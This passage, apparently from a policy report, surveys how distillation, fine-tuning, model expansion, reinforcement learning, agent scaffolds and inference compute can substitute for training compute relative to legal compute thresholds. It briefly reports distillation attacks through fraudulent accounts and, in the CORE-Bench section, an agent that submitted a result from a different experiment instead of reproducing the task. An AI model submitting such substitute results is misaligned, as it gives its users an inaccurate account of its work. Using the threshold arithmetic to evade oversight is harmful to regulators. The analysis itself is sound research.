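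In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and is trained toward the teacher's probabilities at each token. Students whose teachers had learned branching sequences solved 79% of problems with structures that neither model had trained on, compared with 0.7% for a control group. Students whose teachers had learned the extra tables answered only 13% of simple questions about them, and under 1% of questions that required an extra table at every step of a chain. Each teacher was the same size as its student, so the student's small size can't explain the low scores on the tables.

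How much factual knowledge distillation transfers depends largely on the training objective. Tang and Yang first used reverse KL, which mainly penalises a student model for producing text to which its teacher assigns low probability. When they switched to forward KL, which penalises the student for assigning low probability to text the teacher rates as likely, much more factual knowledge transferred. On real tests with reverse KL, the usual objective, distillation raised competition mathematics scores by 6.5 percentage points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

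*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) found a related weakness in distilled models released by other developers. These models often recalled fewer facts than reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes fewer than the base models they started from. The distilled models had learned to imitate the wording of self-correction, but often kept the wrong answer. A developer can supply some missing facts through retrieval, so this weakness is less of an obstacle than a failure to reason would be.

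Safety behaviour doesn't transfer reliably either. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. On ordinary prompts, the distilled models gave stereotyped answers 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the instruction-tuned models. The distilled models protected private information better, leaking it in about 50% of cases under one kind of attack, while the instruction-tuned models leaked it in 97%. A small student may therefore have much of its teacher's reasoning ability and a different set of safety problems.

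The gaps on untargeted tasks also affect how much to trust a student's benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) observes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also suggests that models below some size may be too small for strong general abilities, however developers distil them. If so, a compute-equivalent gain measured on a popular benchmark would overstate what distillation adds on other tasks.

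### What the disputes show

AI companies believe that distillation transfers valuable capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic argues that competitors can gain powerful capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. It also acknowledges that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a similar accusation against Moonshot. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development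 strategy.

The accusers have commercial and political reasons to stress the effect of distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The agencies speak of "billions of tokens", whereas a large model trains on trillions. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of a 15-trillion-token training set, so teacher outputs on that scale can improve a model but cannot replace its pretraining. Generating them would also add little to the model's legally counted compute. A teacher with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^21 FLOP to write ten billion tokens, which is under a thousandth of the European threshold.

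### Fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. They considered the case of a developer that describes a second round of general training as fine-tuning, and asked how much extra compute would make a measurable difference.

Their answer of 14.4% comes from the scaling law in the *Chinchilla* paper, which studied how prediction error falls as training compute grows. Test error in that study varied by about 1% by chance, so they required a fall of 2% to be confident of a real improvement. Under the scaling law, error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15. A 2% fall therefore requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times as much compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

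The 14% figure is an estimate of when additional general training becomes statistically detectable. It is not a minimum for acquiring a new ability, nor does it come from an experiment on fine-tuning. In the paper's own examples, three families of models, one of them specialised in mathematics, improved on tests after fine-tuning that took less than 10% of their original compute. The paper also cites a method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1%. A company that wants a small model to do one job well can therefore use far less than 14%.

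### Model expansion

A developer can also enlarge a trained model instead of training a new one from scratch. The developer copies the small model's weights into part of a larger network, initializes the remaining weights and then trains the larger network. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained.

Pistillo and Villalobos report savings of 20% to 76% over training the larger model from scratch. The studies behind these figures compared models at similar performance, which makes them better evidence than most of the distillation results. But the savings vary widely between models. One method saved 45% on BERT-Base, an early language model, and 23% on GPT2-Medium. Another saved 60% on a small GPT model, 39% on BERT-Base, and 76% on DeiT-B, which classifies images. For language models, the evidence therefore better supports a saving of 20% to 60%. The models tested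 were also hundreds or thousands of times smaller than those near the legal thresholds.

The European count includes the compute used to train the original weights, so expansion lowers the count only if it reduces the total compute needed. If expansion cut compute by half, a model that would have needed 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch could reach the same performance with 9 × 10^24 and stay below the 10^25 threshold. A model that would have needed five times the threshold would still exceed it with the 76% saving.

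### Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

Developers who use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning need problems whose answers a computer can check. The coding company Cursor describes one way to produce such problems in *Introducing Composer 2.5*. An AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained must rebuild it. The program's existing tests determine the reward.

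Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that training a pretrained model to reason improved its abilities far more per operation than further pretraining. They compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that they believed OpenAI had built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest MATH problems. They guessed that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took about a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute and raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 71%.

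The o1 comparison overstates what training alone achieved, because o1-high also uses much more computation on each answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the early returns were high because developers started from a very low base. He estimates that a developer must typically increase reinforcement learning compute 10,000 times to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Epoch AI replied in a 2026 article that this figure depends on slopes read from a few points on OpenAI charts whose compute axes had no numbers, and that training methods have probably become much more efficient since then. Neither side has good data on current models, but it is plausible, as Ord argues, that a model with little reasoning training can improve a lot with little additional compute, and that further gains require more.

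The benefit also depends on the knowledge already stored in the base model. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on rare facts and tested it on different facts that it had probably seen in pretraining but could not recall. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 0% to 10.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached only 1%. They conclude that reinforcement learning improves access to stored knowledge. Such a gain therefore depends partly on resources already spent on pretraining.

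Cursor's models show how much later training can now improve a model. The company started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, trained it further on code and then used reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 61.3 on the company's own coding test, up from 36.0 for the base model. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repair, the score rose from 65.1 to 73.7, though Moonshot, using its own software, had reported 73.0 for the base model. The gain was largest on Cursor's own test, which most resembled the training, but the score on the public Terminal-Bench also rose, from 47.3 to 61.7.

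Cursor says that 85% of the compute for the successor, Composer 2.5, went into additional training and reinforcement learning, a much larger share than the small supplement Epoch AI described for o1. If the share refers to training operations, the finished model took 6.7 times as much compute as its base, Kimi K2.5. That base uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so it would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and it may well be below it. Composer 2.5 would exceed that threshold if the base had trained on only 8 trillion tokens, about half as many as Llama 3.3. For Composer 2.5 to reach the American threshold of 10^26, the base would have needed about 78 trillion. Composer 2.5 is therefore probably above the European threshold and below the American one. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it ranked third on an independent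 index of coding agents.

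## Retrieval, tools and agent scaffolds

Improvements to the software around a model leave its weights unchanged and add almost nothing to its counted compute, unlike the later training behind Composer 2.5. Their benefit varies widely with the model and the task, and some scaffolds make a model perform worse.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent software, divides a scaffold's work into six jobs. The scaffold shows the model its surroundings, selects the text for each call, runs the loop of calls, carries out the model's chosen actions, stores files and progress, and checks the results. The model supplies the language and reasoning, but on its own it cannot open a file, run a program or remember a previous task.

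### What each part takes over

A scaffold lets software do some of the work that the weights would otherwise have to do.

| Part | What it supplies from outside the weights | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | facts | ask for the right text and judge whether to trust it |
| Code interpreter | calculation | write a correct program |
| Memory and skill stores | experience from earlier tasks | recognise when an old lesson applies |
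| Control loop | a routine for planning and checking | make a sensible plan and respond to what the checks find |

A typical retrieval program splits documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds them to the model's input. The model still needs enough reading comprehension to use them. A company can correct a fact by replacing a document.

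A code interpreter runs programs that the model writes. A model that multiplies two twelve-digit numbers without an interpreter may well get a digit wrong, but with one it can write a one-line program that returns the exact product. If the model writes the wrong formula, the answer will be wrong even though the arithmetic is exact.

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both memory and skill stores. The memory bank holds notes from earlier tasks, such as common failures and how to fix them, and the scaffold has rules for when the agent should consult it. A skill is a folder with a short description and ready-made scripts. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the agent first loads only the descriptions and opens the full instructions when it needs them.

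In ReCreate, Claude Opus 4.5 studied records of the smaller GPT-5 mini working on about 20 practice tasks per subject, then rewrote the small model's instructions, tools and memory. Across 13 sets of test tasks, GPT-5 mini averaged 66.2 with the new scaffolds and 60.1 with the best of three human-designed methods. When GPT-5 mini did the rewriting itself, the new scaffolds did not beat the human designs in most fields. The scaffold therefore seems to have passed some of the larger model's ability to the smaller one, much as distillation does, but without training.

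The control loop calls the model again after each action and gives it the result. Without a loop, the model gives one answer and stops, so it cannot detect that a command failed. Some loops also use separate calls for planning, acting and reviewing.

### From bug report to tested patch

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, contains 500 real problem reports from 12 Python projects. Suppose that one report describes a web framework that crashes when a visitor leaves a date field blank. A scaffold might handle it as follows:

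1. The scaffold opens an isolated copy of the project and gives the model the report and a list of commands it may use.
2. The model asks for a search of the code that handles dates. The scaffold runs the search and returns the matching lines.
3. The model opens the most likely file. The scaffold shows only the part around the match, which saves space in the model's input.
4. The model writes a short script that submits a blank date. The scaffold runs it and returns the crash message, which identifies the failing line.
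5. The model edits that line so that the program accepts a blank value.
6. The scaffold reruns the script, which now works, and then the project's own tests. One fails because another function relied on the old behaviour. The model revises its edit, and all the tests pass.
7. The scaffold collects the changes into a patch. The benchmark applies the patch to a clean copy of the project and runs hidden tests that the agent has never seen.

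The model produces only text, and the scaffold turns some of that text into actions. A small procedural error can therefore make a correct repair fail. Hao and colleagues found that agents often committed their edits to the project's version history too early, which left the submitted patch empty. Adding a check just before submission could raise an agent's success rate by more than 2%.

Scaffolds differ in how much of this sequence they fix in advance. Agentless always locates the fault, repairs it and then validates the repair, with no open-ended loop. mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python and leaves most decisions to the model. OpenHands provides a much larger workspace with file editing, web browsing and an interactive Python session.

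### Early estimates

Researchers were trying to replace parameters with outside resources before agents became common. DeepMind's RETRO (2021), a language model with about 7.5 billion parameters, looked up passages similar to its input in a database of 2 trillion tokens and used them to predict what came next. On the Pile, a large collection of varied text, it performed about as well as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. If the two models had trained on equal amounts of text, the usual formula would put RETRO's training compute at roughly one twenty-fifth of GPT-3's.

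That comparison measured text prediction, and some of the gain came from copying passages that overlapped with the test text. So it doesn't show that RETRO could reason or follow instructions as well as a model 25 times its size. RETRO also learned to use its database during training, whereas most current products add retrieval to a finished model. But DeepMind found that it could add the method to an existing model with a little further training.

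Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey of compute-equivalent gains covered a wider range of techniques, which it grouped into tool use, prompting, scaffolding, selecting the best of several answers, and generating better training data. Some techniques improved performance as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues calculated the gains entirely from other researchers' published results, on models that are now several generations old. The figures show that additions that needed little compute could once substitute for a lot of training compute on particular tests, but a regulator can't apply these figures to current agents.

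### Changing only the scaffold

More recent experiments keep the model fixed and change the scaffold. Starace (2026) published the hypotheses and design of *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* before collecting data. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that can require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The study used 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, and planned to run each of five models with each of three scaffolds, three times per question. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

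In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan without tools, and a fresh call then carries it out. Planner-actor-rater adds a call that reviews the answer and can send it back for more work. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the harder Level 2 questions. The last two columns show the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scaffold.

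| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap at Level 2 | Gap at Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 4 |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The Claude models fit that prediction at Level 1, where the gap falls from 25 points for Haiku, the weakest, to 3 for Opus, the strongest, but at Level 2 Opus has the largest gap. A statistical test confirmed that scaffold effects differed between models, but not in the predicted direction, so Starace rejected the hypothesis.

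The result for Opus is less certain than it looks. The table leaves out 314 runs that ended because of a software fault affecting only the Claude models. If those runs count as wrong answers, the Level 2 gap for Opus falls from 28 points to 14. The ReAct scaffold also had a web browser instead of a search tool and had no text editor, so some of the improvement over ReAct may come from the difference in tools.

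The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so they allow a cleaner comparison. At Level 2, their scores differed by 26 points for Haiku, 11 for Gemini and less than 5 for the other three models. Haiku, the weakest model, was therefore the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold, as Starace originally expected. But sensitivity did not always mean improvement, because Haiku did much worse with planner-then-executor than with plain ReAct.

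The better scaffolds did not use more computation. At Level 2, ReAct made an average of 22.0 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for planner-actor-rater and 6.4 for planner-then-executor. The planning scaffolds also produced less text. Gemini with planner-then-executor had the highest Level 2 score and the lowest cost per correct answer, at $0.23.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENCYBENCH*, found that scaffolds had similarly uneven effects on longer tasks. Their benchmark has 32 scenarios, such as building a board game in stages, which take an average of 90 tool calls and a million tokens. They ran six models on ten of the scenarios, using their own scaffold, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Switching from the researchers' scaffold to Anthropic's raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 50.8 to 71.3 but lowered GPT-5.2's from 57.4 to 53.5, which reversed the two models' ranking.

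Li and colleagues say that models perform better in their makers' scaffolds. Their evidence is mostly the Claude result, since GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points from OpenAI's scaffold, a small difference over ten scenarios. Results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, suggest the opposite. According to Guo and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 76.4% in an outside scaffold, Meta-Harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's scaffold and 80.2% in TongAgents.

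### Why the same model succeeds and fails

The same model can score very differently on CORE-Bench depending on its scaffold. In each task, an agent must reproduce a result from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested several scaffolds on a corrected set of 39 tasks. With the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex CLI but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, an open-source scaffold. That was GPT-5.4's lowest score in any of the scaffolds, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 got its highest score, 100%, in CORE-Agent.

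In one task, the agent had to rerun a program that classifies data and report its accuracy. With Codex CLI, the program crashed because its folder's path exceeded a system length limit that applies when several processes share data. GPT-5.4 found the cause, changed the setting that started the extra processes and reran the program successfully.

With CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 found that the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist, a fault caused by the scaffold. It searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from a different experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 met a similar fault in CORE-Agent but repaired the links and solved the task.

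Records of other runs show the same habits on a larger scale. Agents that repaired the original code succeeded 95.2% of the time, while those that replaced it with their own version succeeded 67.8% of the time. The rates were almost unchanged, at 96% and 68%, on the 26 tasks where agents tried both approaches, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise mainly because hard tasks push agents into rewriting. Agents in Codex CLI repaired the code directly 82% of the time, compared with 49% in CORE-Agent.

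A model can also get the same score with two scaffolds while solving different problems. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on CORE-Bench with both CORE-Agent and another scaffold, OpenCode, but it solved 12 of the 39 tasks with only one of them.

Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger sample. They compared five leading open-source scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite. Between them, the scaffolds solved 184 problems. The best single scaffold solved 147, and only 52 problems were solved by all five.

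Hao and colleagues treat the 37 problems that the best scaffold missed as ones that a better design could solve. That is probably too optimistic, because agents vary between runs, and a second run of the best scaffold would also solve some problems that the first had missed. A developer would also have to know in advance which scaffold suits which problem. Even so, an evaluator who tried only one scaffold could easily conclude, wrongly, that GPT-4o was unable to solve some problems.

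### Scaffold upgrades and model upgrades

In figures from a survey by Guo and colleagues, changing the scaffold affected scores on SWE-bench Verified nearly as much as changing the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% with an early version of SWE-agent to 53.6% with PatchPilot, a difference of 20 points. When the scaffold was an expanded version of SWE-agent, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%, or about 24 points.

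The 20-point figure probably overstates the scaffold's effect, because the lowest score, 33.6%, very likely belongs to an older model. That result is dated 20 June 2024, and wherever the survey specifies a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the version is from October 2024. The other five results range from 49.0% to 53.6%, a spread of less than 5 points.

The table shows the range for several models, including results that model makers reported with their own software.

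| Model | Number of scaffolds | Lowest | Highest | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 |

The differences are smaller for later models. Stronger models may need less help because their developers have trained them to plan and use tools, or they may leave fewer unsolved problems for a scaffold to help solve. The table can't distinguish between these explanations, and the results also differ in reasoning settings. Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8% with extended reasoning and 74.4% with a medium setting, and this gap of 2.4 percentage points is over half of the difference in the last row.

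Results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 give less reason to expect scaffold effects to disappear. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results from at least three scaffolds. The difference between a model's best and worst scaffold had a median of 13.6 points and was at least 10 points for 14 of the models. Recent models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro had some of the largest differences. The results come from public leaderboard entries rather than a controlled experiment, and the teams that submitted them may have put very different amounts of effort into tuning.

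Some of the scaffolds also use much more computation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in a scaffold called Terminus 2, with a median input of 79,000 tokens per attempt, and 76.4% in Meta-Harness, with a median of 755,000 tokens. Unlike the GAIA gains, that improvement may depend partly on extra inference compute.

Scores for the same model vary most between scaffolds in web browsing. On WebArena, which tests agents on working copies of shopping sites, forums and similar services, GPT-4o solved 13.1% of tasks with a minimal baseline and 54.6% with WebOperator, a specialised scaffold. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, rose from 5.6% to 48.5% with AgentSymbiotic. Guo and colleagues warn that complete web agents can also differ in their training data, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gain.

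### When a scaffold adds little or does harm

More elaborate scaffolds are not reliably better. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, which has 100 lines of code, and 77.6% with the far larger OpenHands. On AgencyBench, Gemini 3 Pro scored between 45.9 and 46.9 in all three scaffolds. Starace expected a planner-then-executor scaffold to help with questions that included documents, but only one of ten comparisons supported this, and it no longer did when the faulty runs were excluded.

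Some scaffold changes lowered a model's score sharply. On the easier GAIA questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 45.9% correctly with ReAct and 22.6% with planner-then-executor. Starace does not establish why. Plausibly, a weak model's plan contains mistakes, and the second call follows the plan instead of adjusting to what it finds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, did best with planner-then-executor. On AgencyBench, the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 in the researchers' scaffold and 37.7 in OpenAI's.

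These losses matter for the avoidance argument because Haiku is the kind of model a developer might hope to improve with software. A scaffold that works for a frontier model may not help a smaller one, so the developer may have to search for a scaffold again for each model, as Yang and colleagues did.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against large scaffold effects. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B with two scaffolds in eight scientific fields, over more than 25,000 runs. The tasks ranged from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown compounds. The researchers also used separate questions to measure each model's knowledge and reasoning in each field.

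They then estimated each factor's share of the differences in success that their statistical model could explain. The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%, the environment and the breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They concluded that progress will require better models rather than more scaffold engineering.

The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than that. The two scaffolds were ReAct, in which the model writes its reasoning and tool requests as ordinary text, and a version that uses a structured format for the requests. Both had the same tools and almost the same loop. The 1.5% share therefore measures the effect of changing the format, not of adding retrieval, memory or a reviewer. It also depends on the choice of models, and the three tested differed greatly in ability.

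Another part of the study better shows what a scaffold can't supply. The researchers gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run and let them continue. In tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as building a machine-learning model, one or two steps improved on the usual results. When agents had to identify an unknown compound or the ions in a solution, the steps helped only if they contained nearly the whole solution to the task. In the runs whose reasoning the researchers analysed, 68% of the time agents ignored evidence they had gathered, so a scaffold that gives the model a test result doesn't ensure that the model will use it.

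### Converting scores into training compute

To convert a scaffold's benefit into a compute-equivalent gain, a researcher needs to know how the test score rises with training compute when nothing else changes. No such curve exists for most current models, because companies often keep training compute secret and a new model usually differs in data and training methods as well as compute. Opus 4 scored 24 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, but that difference doesn't show how much more training compute the older design would have needed to improve by the same amount.

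Even with such a curve, one scaffold would not have one value. Guo and colleagues report these Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores for two OpenAI models in two scaffolds:

| Model | Terminus 2 | Codex CLI | Gain from changing scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.2% | 49.6% | 14.4 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 62.9% | 8.9 points |
| Gain from changing model | 18.8 points | 13.3 points | |

Changing GPT-5's scaffold improved its score about three-quarters as much as switching to GPT-5.2 within Terminus 2. The same scaffold change helped GPT-5.2 much less. Starting from GPT-5 in Terminus 2, the separate gains from changing the model and changing the scaffold add up to 33.2 points, but making both changes gave only 27.7. The better model and the better scaffold evidently solved some of the same tasks.

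The choice of baseline can matter even more. On CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 scores 44 points higher with Codex CLI than with CORE-Agent. Against OpenCode, the advantage is about 10 points, even though GPT-5.4 had a higher reasoning setting there. Using no scaffold as the baseline doesn't solve the problem, because a model that can't run code can't attempt these tasks, whatever its size.

Some gains from scaffolds can't be expressed as an equivalent increase in training compute. A model of any size lacks information about events that happened after its training data ended, but with web search even a small model may be able to answer questions about them. No amount of additional training on the old data would match that gain.

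When two systems both solve nearly every task in a test, the test can't measure how much more capable one is than the other. A small model that scores 98% with a scaffold might be as capable as a model trained with ten times its compute, or only as capable as one trained with twice as much.

Finally, readers may expect a compute-equivalent gain on one test to mean similar gains elsewhere. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) examined that expectation for fine-tuned models in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. They studied seven public models that other developers had trained on records of software repair, which scored between 13 and 33 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the models they were built from.

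The researchers then tested these models on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and on three other kinds of coding task that used code from Django. Django supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified, so a general improvement in coding should have shown up on those three tasks. Across all the tests, scores fell in 18 of 28 comparisons with the original models and rose in 10. One model rose from 7.0% to 37.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but its score for repairing a single broken method in Django fell from 47.4% to 13.9%, partly because it sometimes failed to follow instructions.

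That study concerns fine-tuning. A scaffold leaves the model's other abilities intact because a developer can remove it. But developers also tune scaffolds to benchmarks, so a gain on one test may not carry over to others.

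## Trading training compute for inference compute

Some of the scaffolds that raised scores on Terminal-Bench also used much more inference compute, which can raise a score even when the scaffold stays the same. None of the four laws mentions the compute a model uses to answer users after release. A developer could therefore train a smaller model and use more compute each time someone uses it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute, and on how often people use the model.

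### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A model can use extra computation for one long attempt or several separate ones. In a long attempt, it writes out intermediate steps, and each new token can draw on the steps before it. With separate attempts, the system asks the model the same question many times, gets varied answers and picks one. Search combines the two approaches by extending several partial solutions, scoring them and continuing with the most promising.

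If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5% on every problem, fifty attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success on each. But a model that averages 5% on a whole test might solve one problem in twenty every time and never solve the rest, in which case more attempts add nothing. Most tests fall between these cases. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that putting the average score into the formula therefore overstates the gain.

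*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts improve a model's results. On SWE-bench Lite, the open-weight DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of problems in one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best single-attempt score at the time was 43%. Repeated attempts did not help every model, and the Pythia family of small research models solved no problems from a programming-contest set even in 10,000 attempts.

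The 56% figure counts a problem as solved if any of the 250 patches passed the benchmark's own tests. A programmer fixing a new bug would rarely have such tests in advance and would need another way to identify a correct patch. Brown and colleagues show how hard this can be on the MATH benchmark. When they checked every attempt against the answer key, Llama 3 8B had produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and to 98.44% in 10,000. When the system had to choose one answer without the key, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement in accuracy from 100 to 10,000 attempts was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

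### Why the checker matters

Programmers can check a program automatically by running tests, but the tests may miss mistakes. Suppose a weak model writes a correct program 20% of the time and a wrong program that still passes the tests 10% of the time. If the system discards every program that fails and tries again until one passes, only two-thirds of the programs it accepts will be correct, however large its inference budget. A stronger model that gets 70% right on its first attempt does better.

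*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern on two sets of short programming problems. Each benchmark's original tests served as the checker, and a much fuller set of tests determined which programs were correct. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the checker, and several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling. When wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

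Those were simple tasks and 2024 models, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports the same link between a model's accuracy and its rate of false passes on three coding benchmarks. The ceiling disappears if the checker accepts only correct answers, as formal proof checkers do. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from a mathematical model, in which extra inference is a better use of compute than extra training when the judge is good and the task is easy enough.

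Feedback during a long attempt matters too. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six frontier models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and let them resubmit answers. The models learned whether each submission was correct in one condition, and only that the system had saved it in the other. Resubmitting helped on all five benchmarks in this experiment. Knowing whether an answer was correct mattered most on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

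AISI's research summary *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The institute suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack on a computer system. Cyberattacks are among the harms that led lawmakers to set thresholds, and because an agent can test them, this limit is less reassuring for cyberattacks than for medical advice.

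### Exchange rates

Researchers usually express the trade in orders of magnitude. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson compared several techniques and found that, as a rule of thumb, each can save about one order of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes this rule. A developer who uses a technique to reduce training compute saves about one order of magnitude and needs one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute.

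Toby Ord turned such estimates into a formula. In the original version of his essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, he puts the value of one order of inference compute at half an order to one order of pretraining compute. For a quick estimate he uses a figure near the middle:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference

If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP gets 100 times its usual inference compute, the formula adds 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 orders of magnitude, so the model should perform like one trained with about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a later version for the research centre GovAI, gives a larger example, in which 10,000 times more inference compute lifts a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to the level of one trained with 10^27. The formula gives slightly less, about 6 × 10^26, which is still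 well over the American threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that increasing inference compute by two to three orders of magnitude usually saves about two orders of magnitude of training compute, after which gains level off. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that an increase of five to six orders of magnitude saves three to four. The most recent estimate, in Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), is based on public test results.

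The last column below converts each estimate into the extra inference compute needed to offset a tenfold cut in training compute. Where both columns give ranges, it pairs low figures with low and high with high, except in rows where a single order of magnitude yields a range.

| Estimate | Orders of inference spent | Orders of training saved | Inference multiple for a tenfold training cut |
|---|---|---|---|
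| Villalobos and Atkinson, one technique | 1 to 2 | about 1 | 10 to 100 |
| Ord, range | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 10 to 100 |
| Forethought, formula | 1 | 0.7 | 27 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 2 to 3 | about 2 | 10 to 32 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 5 to 6 | 3 to 4 | 32 to 46 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 1.4 | 1 | 25 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 1.2 | 1 | 14 |

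The figures for mathematics and coding are larger because a computer can check many of the answers, which lets the developer replace more training compute with inference compute. Saving each order of magnitude of training compute still requires at least as much inference compute as on other tasks.

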